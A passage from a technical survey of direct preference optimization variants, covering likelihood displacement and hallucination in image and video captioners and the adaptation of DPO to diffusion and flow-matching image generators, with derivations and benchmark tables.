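Pipano and colleagues call a function displacement-resistant if its lowest point is at a ratio of 1 or more. They prove that this condition is necessary for preventing displacement, but not that it is sufficient. They choose $f(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, replaces DPO's implicit reward with $\beta(\log t)/t$. This divides $\beta$ by the ratio, so when an output's probability halves, its $\beta$ doubles, and a further fall lowers its score by more. Because SquaredPO still depends only on the difference between two scores, it fits the general form of Bareilles and colleagues. However, its score rises only until an output is $e$ times as probable as under the reference model, and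 then falls as the probability increases further.

When Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained on comparisons of Reddit post summaries, the preferred summaries lost probability under both DPO and SquaredPO, but less under SquaredPO. Of the preferred summaries whose probability fell in the first pass through the data, 99.63% kept losing probability in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. GPT-4 compared the trained models' summaries with the original model's. DPO's summaries won 51.8% of the time after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four, while SquaredPO's win rate stayed between 50.6% and 51.0%. SquaredPO prevented the damage from long training but improved little on the original model. After a single pass, the two methods were nearly equal on standard chatbot benchmarks. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for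 SquaredPO.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, avoid a margin loss for the most troublesome pairs, those in which the model gives both replies similar likelihoods. Their method, ComPO, makes small random changes to the parameters and tests each one for individual monotonicity, meaning that it raises the preferred reply's likelihood and lowers the rejected one's. It then combines the results into a direction for the next update. ComPO can therefore learn from similar pairs that a CHES filter would discard. The combined update can still make some preferred replies less likely, because the small trial changes can pass the test without the final update doing so.

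## Training models that describe images and video

A captioner describes an image or a video in words. Current captioners are usually vision-language models: a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a language model uses these vectors and a written request to produce the description token by token. DPO therefore works as it does for a chatbot, except that the background now includes the image $m$ as well as the request $q$, so the implicit reward of a caption $y$ is

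$$r(m,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y|m,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|m,q)}$$

The margin theorem and the one-step condition also apply to models that describe images, since neither depends on what the background contains. But training can now make a preferred caption more probable because it has a style that annotators like regardless of the image, rather than because it fits the image. If so, training may do nothing to reduce hallucination, the description of things that are not in the image, which most of this research tries to correct.

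### Ratings before comparisons

Before DPO existed, researchers trained captioners on human ratings of single captions rather than comparisons. *Reinforcing an Image Caption Generator Using Off-Line Human Feedback* (Sharma, Levinboim and colleagues, 2019) used such ratings as rewards for reinforcement learning. It had several orders of magnitude fewer ratings than ordinary training captions, but a second group of judges found that the captioner had improved on new images.

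Adarsh and colleagues, who also used ratings, started with a small captioner trained on Flickr8k, a set of about 8,000 images with five captions each. One of its captions got a man and a horse right but was wrong about grass and dogs, and the evaluator gave it −0.3. The captioner learned from the critic's ratings and from captions that people preferred to its own. The loss never compares the preferred caption with the model's, though the two would have made a natural pair.

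The captioner's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference captions, rose from 9.19 to 13.5. It is unclear how much of this gain came from the ratings. Subtracting a rating from the loss changes the parameters only if a gradient passes through the rating, and the paper does not explain how a gradient could pass through a rating of words the model has already chosen. It also reports no control model trained on the preferred captions without the ratings.

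### How developers make pairs

Later work uses real pairs, though often nobody has chosen between two finished captions. In RLHF-V, a widely used dataset of more than 5,000 images, annotators gave feedback on individual segments of a response and corrected the faulty ones. The corrected response is preferred to the original. These pairs are informative because they differ mainly in the facts. But because they share most of their wording, training that lowers the probability of the rejected response is more likely to cause a large drop in the probability of the preferred one too.

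Other developers leave the choice to a model. *Structured Stateful Relational Scripts with a High-Quality Dataset* (2026) describes a captioner for video with sound, built on Qwen3-Omni, that wrote 20 captions for each clip. A judge model picked one preferred caption and rejected up to three others, one each for the worst visual errors, the worst audio errors, and the worst errors in timing or in matching sound to picture. The judge compared the captions with a reference text without seeing the clip again, so any mistake in that text could affect its choice. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) uses a trained classifier to estimate how likely each of the model's responses is to contain a hallucination. *Captioning for Text-Video Retrieval via Dual-Group Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks captions by their relevance scores in video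 search. The datasets can be small, since *AVC-DPO* (2025) used 711 pairs about spatial content and 1,280 about events over time.

Researchers can also produce the worse caption deliberately. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025) adds hallucinations to a response and uses the result as the rejected one. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write the preferred captions with a full view of each image. The model in training wrote the rejected ones, either from the image or by continuing the opening of the preferred caption, with or without the image. This is inexpensive, but the label depends on how a caption was produced, not on whether it is correct. Training on GPT-4o's captions may also teach the model to imitate their style.

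*RICO* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to find what a caption gets wrong or leaves out. A captioner writes a first caption, FLUX.1-dev generates a picture from it, and GPT-4o compares this picture with the original image and revises the caption. If the caption says only "buses" and the generated picture shows three where the original shows two, GPT-4o can add the number. The cycle then runs once more. RICO uses the generated picture only to help GPT-4o revise the caption, not to score the caption by how well the original image can be rebuilt from it.

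Because this process is slow, Wang, Cai and colleagues also used DPO to train Qwen2-VL to write the better captions directly. Each pair contains a first caption and its final revision, which is marked as preferred because revising usually helped. On CapsBench, which tests whether a caption contains the answers to questions about the image, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 55.3%, compared with 59.0% for the full process. Ordinary fine-tuning on the revised captions alone reached 51.2%, so the comparisons added about four of the 13 points gained. The revisions add missing details, so the preferred captions are probably longer, which makes them less likely to lose probability under the one-step condition.

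### Learning a preference without the image

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, asked whether DPO uses the images at all. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters, on 10,000 pairs from the Silkie dataset, then repeated the training without the images. On MMHalBench, a set of questions about images on which GPT-4 grades the answers, the model trained without images did about as well as the other, or slightly better. Training on more data did not help DPO. They call this problem unconditional preference, in which the model learns which kind of answer people prefer without learning to check it against the image.

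Their method, mDPO, adds two terms to the DPO loss. With $m_w$ for the original image and $m_l$ for a randomly cropped copy that has lost visual information, the three terms are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(m_w,q,y_w) - r(m_w,q,y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{image}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(m_w,q,y_w) - r(m_l,q,y_w)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(m_w,q,y_w) - \delta\big)$$

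The image comparison keeps the response fixed and changes only the image, so the model can reduce this term only by making the response depend on the image. The anchor is meant to counter likelihood displacement. Wang, Zhou and colleagues observed that preferred responses often became less probable under DPO, though they do not plot this decrease. The anchor pushes the preferred response's implicit reward above $\delta$, which they set to 0, the reward's value at the start of training. The total loss is the sum of the three terms.

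The anchor makes the preferred output's score less likely to fall but cannot rule it out. In the earlier example, where the preferred output scores $\theta_1$ and the rejected one $2\theta_1$, the anchor's upward push on $\theta_1$ exactly balances DPO's downward push, so the preferred output's score stays at 0 and the margin never grows. If the rejected output scored $3\theta_1$, the preferred output's score would still fall.

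The image comparison can also cause displacement. It compares the same words under two similar images, so the gradients that raise and lower their probability may nearly cancel. The response can even become less probable under both images, as long as its probability falls further under the cropped one. The comparison also has a theoretical problem. In DPO, the term $\beta \log Z$ cancels because both outputs are conditioned on the same input, but here the images differ. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) points out that this leaves an offset that varies between examples, so a margin of zero no longer indicates equal preference for the two images.

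The table shows the results for Bunny and for LLaVA-v1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. MMHalBench scores run from 0 to 6. The last column gives the share of responses on another benchmark, Object HalBench, that mention an object that isn't in the image.

| Model and training | MMHalBench score | MMHalBench hallucination rate | Object HalBench hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny, original | 2.11 | 58% | 43.0% |
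| Bunny, DPO | 2.28 | 56% | 44.3% |
| Bunny, DPO + anchor | 2.36 | 53% | 40.3% |
| Bunny, DPO + image comparison | 2.50 | 48% | 34.3% |
| Bunny, mDPO (all three terms) | 2.96 | 42% | 27.0% |
| LLaVA, original | 2.19 | 57% | 54.7% |
| LLaVA, DPO | 2.14 | 65% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA, mDPO (all three terms) | 2.39 | 54% | 35.7% |

Adding the anchor raised Bunny's score by only 0.08 with plain DPO, but by 0.46 when DPO included the image comparison. The drag within the image comparison may explain why the anchor helped more there. The largest improvement was on questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 under DPO to 4.17. Hallucination may have dropped partly because the models said less. On AMBER, a benchmark of images with annotated objects, Bunny's responses covered 74.1% of the objects after DPO and 67.4% after mDPO. LLaVA's coverage also fell, from 55.1% to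 52.4%.

mDPO's advantage over DPO did not carry over to other data. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, compared the two on RLHF-V's corrected pairs. LLaVA's hallucination rate on MMHalBench fell from 51.0% to 37.5% with DPO, but only to 49.8% with mDPO. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a stronger model, mDPO's answers scored slightly higher than DPO's but contained hallucinations more often, 14.9% of the time against 11.5%. The comparison comes from the developers of a rival method, who kept mDPO's original settings. The data may matter as well. Silkie's responses come from 12 different models, whose styles may give away the better answer without the image. A corrected response has much the same style as the original, so even plain DPO has to learn from the facts.

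Researchers have since looked for better image comparisons. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) argues that cropping images or adding noise teaches a model to detect damaged images rather than differences in content. Its method uses pairs of images that differ in small but meaningful ways, and also compares a response's probability with the image to its probability without one. *PEA-DPO* (Wu, Wang and He, 2026) found that models still often fail to distinguish an image from a copy with the critical content removed.

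### Alt text

Fu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *MCM-DPO*, extended the image comparison to alt text, the short image descriptions that blind and low-vision people use online. Good alt text depends on the surrounding post as well as the image. If a post mentions Elsa, for example, the alt text can name her instead of describing an unknown woman. Each training example therefore combines an image, the text of the post and the alt text. The loss compares the correct combination with seven others, made by replacing one, two or all three of these parts with worse versions.

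The preferred alt text came from users of Twitter and Pinterest, with grammar corrections by Google's Gemini. Gemini also wrote the inferior versions, and Fu and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini chose the user's text whichever of the two it saw first. They first fine-tuned LLaVA-1.6 on 202,000 examples of alt text, then trained it on about 18,000 pairs. The table gives its scores on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with the users' own alt text:

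| Training | Pinterest | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 99.3 | 144.6 |
| + DPO | 157.7 | 146.3 |
| + mDPO | 183.9 | 153.2 |
| + MCM-DPO | 208.0 | 158.7 |

Since users wrote all the preferred texts and Gemini wrote all the rejected ones, a model could gain on this measure partly by learning to write like a user. The human evaluation, in which evaluators favored MCM-DPO in 39% of cases and DPO in 10%, is better evidence that the descriptions improved. Removing the comparison in which all three parts change hurt performance more than removing all the comparisons that change a single part, and cut the Pinterest score to 165.2. This is surprising, because a model can get that comparison right from the alt text alone.

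### Shared words and the rejected term

Huang and colleagues regard likelihood displacement as a main cause of hallucination in vision-language models. Two responses about the same image usually share many correct words, such as the names of visible objects. They argue that when DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response, it also lowers the probability of these shared words in the preferred response. The model then relies on phrases that are common in text, whether or not they fit the image. They call this visual anchor collapse.

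DPO's updates can interfere with each other when two captions are nearly identical. Suppose the preferred caption is "a brown dog beside a red bicycle" and the rejected one has "black" instead of "brown". The opening "a" has the same probability in both captions, so it cancels out of the margin. The words after the color remain in the margin because their probabilities depend on what came before. DPO raises the probability of "dog" after "a brown" and lowers it after "a black". These contexts are so similar that each update partly undoes the other.

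Their method, ACPO, multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward by a number $\hat\alpha$ between 0 and 1. DPO-Shift also does this, but with a fixed number, whereas ACPO recalculates it during training. With $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the two implicit rewards and $|y|$ for a response's length in tokens,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACPO}} = -\log\sigma(r_w - \hat\alpha\, r_l), \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{r_w - \delta\,(|y_w|+|y_l|)}{r_l}\ \text{ limited to } [0,1]$$

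Here $\delta$ is the target margin per token, and training treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. For responses of 40 and 60 tokens and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the target margin is 10. If the rewards are 2 and −4, the margin is 6. The formula then gives an $\hat\alpha$ of 2, which the limit reduces to 1, so the loss is the same as DPO's. If the rejected reward has fallen to −16, the margin is 18 and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.5, which halves the push on the rejected response relative to the preferred one. Huang and colleagues kept $\hat\alpha$ between 0.3 and 0.95 in their experiments. Because $\hat\alpha$ is then always below 1, the two pushes on an opening shared by both responses don't cancel completely, and the opening receives a small upward push.

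They trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 private pairs. Under DPO, the average reward of the preferred responses rose at first, then declined to about +2, while that of the rejected responses fell to −25. ACPO ended at about +10 and −20, with a slightly larger margin and a much higher preferred reward. Even under DPO, the preferred responses were on average more probable than before training, since at their $\beta$ of 0.1 a reward of +2 corresponds to a response almost 500 million times as probable as it was under the reference model.

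ACPO did better than DPO on the benchmarks. On POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether objects are present, the larger model scored 88.48 before preference training, 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO. On MM-IFEval, a test of following instructions, its scores were 0.480, 0.500 and 0.570. The smaller model scored 0.487 on MM-IFEval after DPO and 0.533 after ACPO. When Huang and colleagues fixed $\hat\alpha$ at 1, the POPE score fell to 86.89, the same as with DPO, but when they instead replaced the length-dependent target with a fixed one, it fell only to 88.51. During generation, the ACPO model gave the image 4.66% more attention on average than the DPO model did.

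### Models for video

The probability of preferred responses falls more clearly in models that describe video. *SynPO* (2025), on detailed video captioning, reports that the rewards for preferred and rejected responses fell together under DPO, and that the rejected term dominated the training. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LEANPO*, found the same with LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, where the probabilities fell more steeply than in a Llama 3 chatbot. They attribute the difference to the complexity of video, but the two runs also used different models and data, so other explanations are possible.

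They also noticed that correct reference answers had a low probability under the model, since someone else had written them. Their method, LeanPO, has the model write its own preferred responses. The model sees the video with the correct answer as a hint, responds, and then revises its response. It writes the rejected response from an altered copy of the video, without the hint. LeanPO scores each response by its average log-probability per token, without a reference model, much as SimPO does. It also softens the preference labels to limit the effect of mistaken ones. LeanPO still uses a margin loss, which guarantees nothing about the preferred response's own reward, but that reward was much steadier than under DPO.

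The next table separates the effect of the data from the effect of the loss. Video-MME uses multiple-choice questions, and DREAM-1K measures how well a detailed description matches the events in a video. The standard pairs come from LLaVA-Hound, a public dataset.

| Training | Pairs | Video-MME | DREAM-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 38.8 | 23.3 |
| DPO | Standard | 41.4 | 19.0 |
| DPO | Standard, with reference answers as preferred | 38.7 | 25.8 |
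| SimPO | Standard | 39.6 | 26.1 |
| DPO | Model's own, with hints | 42.4 | 26.3 |
| LeanPO | Model's own, with hints | 43.6 | 26.5 |

With the standard pairs, DPO improved the answers to multiple-choice questions but made the descriptions worse. A fall in the preferred response's probability may matter less when the model chooses among given answers than when it writes a description. Changing either the loss or the pairs was enough to reverse the decline. Plain DPO on the new pairs came within 0.2 points of LeanPO on descriptions, so most of LeanPO's advantage there came from its data.

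### Does displacement cause hallucination?

These studies show that displacement and hallucination can occur together, and that some methods designed to prevent displacement also reduce hallucination. They do not establish that one causes the other. Both could result from a model learning preferences about wording without using the image. The experiment without images by Wang, Zhou and colleagues supports this possibility, because preference training is unlikely to reduce hallucination if the model doesn't use the image, whether or not its preferred responses become more probable.

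The anchor ablation comes close to a test because it changes one term and keeps the same pairs, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues do not report how the anchor changed the probabilities. The anchor also gives the model extra training on good responses, which can help by itself. In the RICO experiments, fine-tuning on the preferred captions alone raised accuracy by nine points. LeanPO's results are harder to interpret because changing the pairs affects both what the model learns and how far its probabilities fall.

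ACPO provides the best evidence for a causal link, because Huang and colleagues used the same pairs for every method and measured both rewards and hallucination. But their DPO model did worse than the original on POPE even though the preferred responses had become more probable on average, so a net loss of probability cannot explain the decline. The later fall in probability from its peak might explain it, as might a loss confined to certain words. Their reward curves cover whole responses, so they do not show whether the names of visible objects lost probability or habitual phrases gained it.

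A more direct test would keep the pairs fixed, vary only the weight of the rejected term, and record which captions gain probability when the preferred ones lose it. If those captions mention absent objects more often, displacement is a likely cause of hallucination. If they are mostly rewordings of the preferred caption, the displacement is benign, as it was when probability shifted from "Yes" to "yes" in Llama-3-8B.

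## Training image generators

Image generators are harder to train on comparisons than captioners because a diffusion model does not compute the probability of an image. Diffusion-DPO, which Bram Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, instead scores an image by how well the model removes noise from it. It trains the generator directly on pairs of images, whereas PrefPaint, *Rich Human Feedback* and online reinforcement learning use a separate network to score images. Diffusion-DPO's denoising score weakens the margin guarantee. The main problem from text also remains, since the model can get worse at denoising the preferred image while the margin grows.

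### From an image's probability to its denoising loss

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between an image's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. *FlowCPO* (2026) notes that calculating this ratio exactly takes too much computation during training. *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (Kim, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) explains how Diffusion-DPO derives from it a ratio that is easy to compute.

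The derivation starts by replacing images with paths. A path is the whole sequence from pure noise $x_T$ to the finished image $x_0$. Its probability is easy to compute because it is a product of the probabilities of the separate denoising steps. Suppose the reward belongs to the path, and an image's reward is the average over the paths that lead to it. Suppose also that the penalty for moving away from the reference model applies to paths. This penalty is never smaller than the penalty on images alone, so it is an upper bound on the original one. The best generator then has the same form as in ordinary DPO, and the term $\beta\log Z$ cancels again. With $c$ for the prompt, the margin is

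$$\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{0:T}|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{0:T}|c)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{0:T}|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{0:T}|c)}\right]$$

The average is over the paths by which the model could have produced the two images, which are impractical to sample. Diffusion-DPO instead creates paths in reverse by adding noise to the finished images. This is an approximation, since the model's own denoising steps may follow different paths.

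The logarithm of a path's probability is a sum over all $T$ steps, which equals $T$ times the average term. Computing the whole sum for every update would still be slow. Because $-\log\sigma$ is convex, by Jensen's inequality the average of the losses at individual steps is never smaller than the loss of the average margin. Diffusion-DPO minimizes this upper bound, which needs only one random timestep per pair at each update.

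The last part of the derivation turns probabilities into errors. Each denoising step is a Gaussian distribution with a fixed variance, so the log-ratio for a step depends only on how far the two models' predictions are from the correct one. After dropping a weight that varies with the timestep and absorbing $T$ into $\beta$, one can write the loss in terms of the squared error $d_\theta(x) = \|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$:

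$$s(x) = \beta\,\big[d_{\mathrm{ref}}(x) - d_\theta(x)\big], \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\log\sigma\big(s(x^w) - s(x^l)\big)$$

An image's score is $\beta$ times the drop in its denoising loss relative to the reference model, measured at a random timestep with random noise.

The constant $\beta$ is much larger than in text. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Jiang, Wen and Liu, 2026) follows Wallace and colleagues in setting it to 3,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD 1.5), a widely used open image generator, and to 5,000 for its larger successor SDXL. Very small changes in error therefore matter. Suppose that, with $\beta$ at 3,000, the preferred image's error falls from 0.1000 to 0.0999 and the rejected image's rises from 0.1200 to 0.1202. The scores are 0.3 and $-0.6$, so the margin is 0.9 and the predicted chance of the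 recorded choice is 71%. If the preferred image's error instead rises to 0.1002 and the rejected image's to 0.1205, the scores are $-0.6$ and $-1.5$, and the margin is again 0.9. As in text, the loss can therefore be the same whether the preferred output improves or deteriorates.

For flow-matching models, the squared error of the predicted velocity replaces that of the predicted noise. *ColorFLUX* (2026) uses this version to colorize old photographs and replaces $\beta$ with $\beta_t = \beta(1-t)^2$, which makes the two versions agree. If the noised image is $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t\epsilon$ and the velocity is $v = \epsilon - x_0$, then $\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)v$. An error in the velocity therefore corresponds to an error in the noise that is $1-t$ times as large, and squaring gives the factor $(1-t)^2$. This factor falls from 0.81 at $t = 0.1$ to 0.01 at $t = 0.9$, where the image is almost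 all noise.

### Pick-a-Pic

Most of this research uses Pick-a-Pic as training data. It is a public collection of human choices between two generated images for the same prompt. According to Jiang and colleagues, its second version has about 900,000 pairs from 58,000 prompts. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) put the cost of collecting Pick-a-Pic at $50,000 in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*.

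The choices are noisy. When people judged the same pairs again, they agreed with the original choice about 70% of the time. Jiang and colleagues infer that about 30% of recorded preferences are inverted, but the share is probably lower, because when two judgments differ, the unusual one may be the second. If every annotator picked the more popular image 82% of the time, two annotators would agree in about 70% of cases.

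The images also become outdated, because a preferred image is only the better of two images from older generators, and a newer model may already produce better ones. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned two models on the preferred images alone. SD 1.5 improved on all five automatic measures, but SDXL got worse on all five. Making the preferred images more probable therefore doesn't always improve a model, even though individual monotonicity requires it.

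Chen and colleagues compared ways of choosing training pairs. They generated four images per prompt and scored them with ImageReward, a model trained to predict human preferences. They then trained with Diffusion-DPO on all six possible pairs, on the pair with the largest difference in score, or on the pair with the smallest. Models learned fastest and reached the best final result when trained on the pairs with the largest difference, and improved slowly on those with the smallest. *Di3PO* (2026) proposes that training is more efficient when the two images look alike except in the region to improve. The two ideas are compatible, because images that look alike can still differ greatly in quality, for example if one has a badly drawn hand. But the one-step condition is more likely to fail for similar outputs, so such pairs may also carry a greater risk of displacement.

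### What remains of the margin guarantee

Applying the theory of Bareilles and colleagues to Diffusion-DPO is a deduction made here, not a published finding. At one fixed timestep and noise draw, the loss has their general form, with the prompt, timestep and noise as the background and the two images as the alternatives. A small gradient step on this single term therefore widens the margin at that timestep and noise draw, unless the margin's gradient is zero.

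The full loss averages over many draws, however, and the guarantee does not survive the averaging. Let $m_i$ be the margin at draw $i$, and $g_i$ its gradient. The step pushes along the average of $\alpha_i g_i$, where the weight $\alpha_i = 1 - \sigma(m_i)$ is large where the model misorders the pair and small where it already orders it correctly. The average margin changes at the rate

$$\Big(\text{average of } \alpha_i g_i\Big)\cdot\Big(\text{average of } g_i\Big)$$

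If all the weights are equal, this is a positive number times a squared length, so it can't be negative. If they differ, the two averages can point in opposite directions.

Consider a model with one parameter and a pair with two equally likely timesteps. The margin is $-2.2$ at the first and $+2.2$ at the second, so the average is zero. Raising the parameter by a small amount raises the first margin by the same amount and lowers the second by twice as much, so the gradients are $+1$ and $-2$. The weights are about 0.90 and 0.10:

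| | Timestep 1 | Timestep 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin before | −2.200 | 2.200 | 0 |
| Gradient | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Weight | 0.90 | 0.10 | |
| Weighted gradient | 0.90 | −0.20 | 0.35 |
| Margin after a step of size 0.1 | −2.165 | 2.130 | −0.018 |

The step raises the parameter by 0.035, which lowers the average loss from 1.205 to 1.193. But the average margin also falls, from zero to $-0.018$, because the margin drops more at the timestep where the model was right than it rises at the one where the model was wrong. By the measure that stands in for log-probability, the preferred image has become less likely relative to the rejected one.

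This can't happen on the first update if it uses the full average, because the trained model and the reference model are then identical, so every margin is zero and every weight is 0.5. The weights become unequal as the margins spread out, which can happen quickly when $\beta$ is in the thousands. The problem comes from applying Jensen's inequality in the derivation above. Before that, the loss depends only on the average margin, and a small update on it would widen that margin. Averaging the margins inside the sigmoid would restore the guarantee, but each update would then need many timesteps per pair.

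The example shows that the average margin can shrink, but not that it often does. The example depends on a parameter that helps at one noise level and does more harm at another. In the published training curves, the average margin widens as intended, and the problem is with the preferred image.

### When the model gets worse at both images

Fu and colleagues trained SD 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic with Diffusion-DPO for 2,000 steps and tracked the denoising losses on preferred and rejected images separately. Both tended to rise, but the loss on rejected images rose faster, so the margin between them widened. Images they generated every 500 steps show the model deteriorating, with oversaturated colors and artificial textures. Automatic preference scores rose at first, then leveled off or declined with longer training.

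This is the counterpart of likelihood displacement in text, with the denoising loss in place of the log-probability. The loss is only a substitute for the log-probability, but the generated pictures also got worse, so the rise in the loss is hard to dismiss as an artifact.

*Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) also reports that DPO-style training of image models is unstable, and attributes this to an imbalance between the two halves of the loss. The gradient of a squared error with respect to the prediction is proportional to the error, so the gradient for the preferred image shrinks as training improves its prediction, while the gradient for the rejected image grows as training worsens its prediction. The sigmoid weight shrinks as the margin grows, but it multiplies both gradients equally and leaves the imbalance unchanged.

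This fits the one-step condition, by which the preferred score can fall only if the rejected output has the longer gradient. Diffusion-DPO training tends to make the rejected gradient longer. To counter this, *Beyond Binary Preference* keeps the direction of the rejected image's gradient but limits its length to that of the preferred image's error. The inner product of two vectors of equal length can't exceed their squared length, so the condition for the preferred score not to fall then holds for the predictions, though not necessarily for the parameters.

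### Limiting the push on the rejected image

The method of Fu and colleagues, Diffusion-SDPO, calculates how strongly a step can push against the rejected image without harming the preferred one. Let $L_w$ and $L_l$ be the denoising losses of the preferred and rejected images, and let $\lambda$ multiply the rejected image's gradient. By the one-step condition, a small step does not raise the preferred loss if the inner product of the two gradients is zero or negative. If it is positive, the preferred loss does not rise as long as

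$$\lambda \le \frac{\|\nabla L_w\|^2}{\nabla L_w\cdot\nabla L_l}$$

In the earlier example with scores $\theta_1$ and $2\theta_1$, the largest safe weight is 0.5. At that weight the two pushes cancel, so the model learns nothing from the pair.

Computing this bound is expensive because the gradients have one entry for each of the model's parameters. Fu and colleagues replace them with gradients with respect to the predicted noise, which are simply the two prediction errors, $g_w$ and $g_l$. Training computes these anyway. The safe weight becomes

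$$\lambda_{\mathrm{safe}} = (1-\mu)\,\frac{\|g_w\|^2}{g_w\cdot g_l}$$

where the slack $\mu$, between 0 and 1, adds a margin of safety. They limit the result to between 0 and 1, and use 1 when the inner product is zero or negative. Suppose that a prediction has only two numbers, with errors of $(0.2, 0.1)$ for the preferred image and $(0.4, -0.1)$ for the rejected one. The squared length is 0.05 and the inner product is 0.07, so the ratio is 0.71. With a slack of 0.6, the safe weight is 0.29.

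The version that needs less computation loses the guarantee. The true bound equals the ratio of errors multiplied by a factor $\rho$, which depends on how the parameters affect the two predictions. When both inner products are positive, $\lambda_{\mathrm{safe}}$ is guaranteed to stay within the true bound only if $1-\mu$ is no larger than $\rho$, which the method never computes. The errors can also point in different directions while the parameter gradients point in similar ones, and the method then applies the full push although it is unsafe. Fu and colleagues recommend raising $\mu$ if the preferred loss drifts upward and lowering it if the margin stops growing, so in practice the protection depends on tuning.

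Even the exact bound holds only for a small step on one pair, at one timestep and with one noise draw. The loss can still rise over a larger step if it curves sharply, and updates for other pairs can interfere.

In tests on SD 1.5, however, the approximation worked about as well as the exact calculation. With suitable slack values, the two produced similar weights throughout training. The exact calculation took 314 seconds per training step, compared with 184 for the approximation and 183 for plain Diffusion-DPO.

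With Diffusion-SDPO, the preferred loss now fell early and stayed low. The rejected loss also fell, but by less, so the margin still grew. The method therefore met only one of the two conditions for individual monotonicity, because the rejected score rose along with the preferred one instead of falling.

### Results on four models

The table shows automatic scores for images generated from the HPS v2 prompts, a standard test set. PickScore is a model trained on Pick-a-Pic's human choices, and HPS v2 is a similar model trained on another dataset. Higher is better in every column.

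| Model and training | PickScore | HPS v2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, original | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | −0.05 |
| SD 1.5, fine-tuned on preferred images | 0.2168 | 0.2838 | 0.66 |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 0.17 |
| SD 1.5, Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2174 | 0.2827 | 0.62 |
| SDXL, original | 0.2290 | 0.2900 | 0.90 |
| SDXL, fine-tuned on preferred images | 0.2228 | 0.2883 | 0.85 |
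| SDXL, Diffusion-DPO | 0.2288 | 0.2927 | 1.02 |
| SDXL, Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2308 | 0.2938 | 1.03 |

On SD 1.5, images from Diffusion-SDPO beat those from Diffusion-DPO 67.9% of the time, averaged over five automatic scorers. But ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred images did about as well, so these results do not show that the model learned anything from the rejected images. SDXL is a better test because fine-tuning on the preferred images made it worse. Diffusion-SDPO still beat Diffusion-DPO there, but only 55.1% of the time.

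Much of the gain on SD 1.5 came from simply weakening the push on the rejected image, and less came from choosing the weight separately for each pair. A fixed weight raised PickScore from 0.2131 to 0.2158, and an adaptive weight raised it to 0.2174. DPO-Positive, the method from text that penalizes a fall in the preferred output's probability, reached only 0.2144.

Fu and colleagues also added the safeguard to two related methods, DMPO and DSPO. On SD 1.5, DMPO's loss on preferred images had drifted upward, as Diffusion-DPO's had, and DMPO gained about as much from the safeguard, with a win rate of 68.9% over its original version. DSPO already gives the preferred image more weight as training goes on, and its win rate was only 51.9%. These results suggest that the safeguard helps by protecting the preferred image, but the pattern did not recur on SDXL, where DSPO gained the most of the three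 methods.

Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images, uses a transformer instead of the older network design of SD 1.5 and SDXL. Fu and colleagues trained it on about 33,000 pairs. Diffusion-DPO changed the model very little. The safeguard raised the model's score on DPG-Bench, which tests whether images match long prompts, from 83.7 to 84.8, and its score on ImgEdit, an editing benchmark, from 4.00 to 4.11. Its score on GenEval, which tests for the right objects in the right arrangement, stayed at 0.89.

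The most dramatic result concerns FLUX.1-dev, a flow-matching model with 12 billion parameters that Fu and colleagues trained on 186,000 private pairs:

| Training of FLUX.1-dev | Learning rate | GenEval | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Diffusion-DPO | $10^{-5}$ | 0.23 | −0.78 |
| Diffusion-DPO | $10^{-7}$ | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| Diffusion-SDPO | $10^{-5}$ | 0.71 | 1.11 |

Plain Diffusion-DPO ruined the model at the higher learning rate and left it almost unchanged at the lower one. With the safeguard, the model improved at the higher rate. The table has no results for the wide range between the two rates, though, and plain Diffusion-DPO might have worked at a rate in that range.

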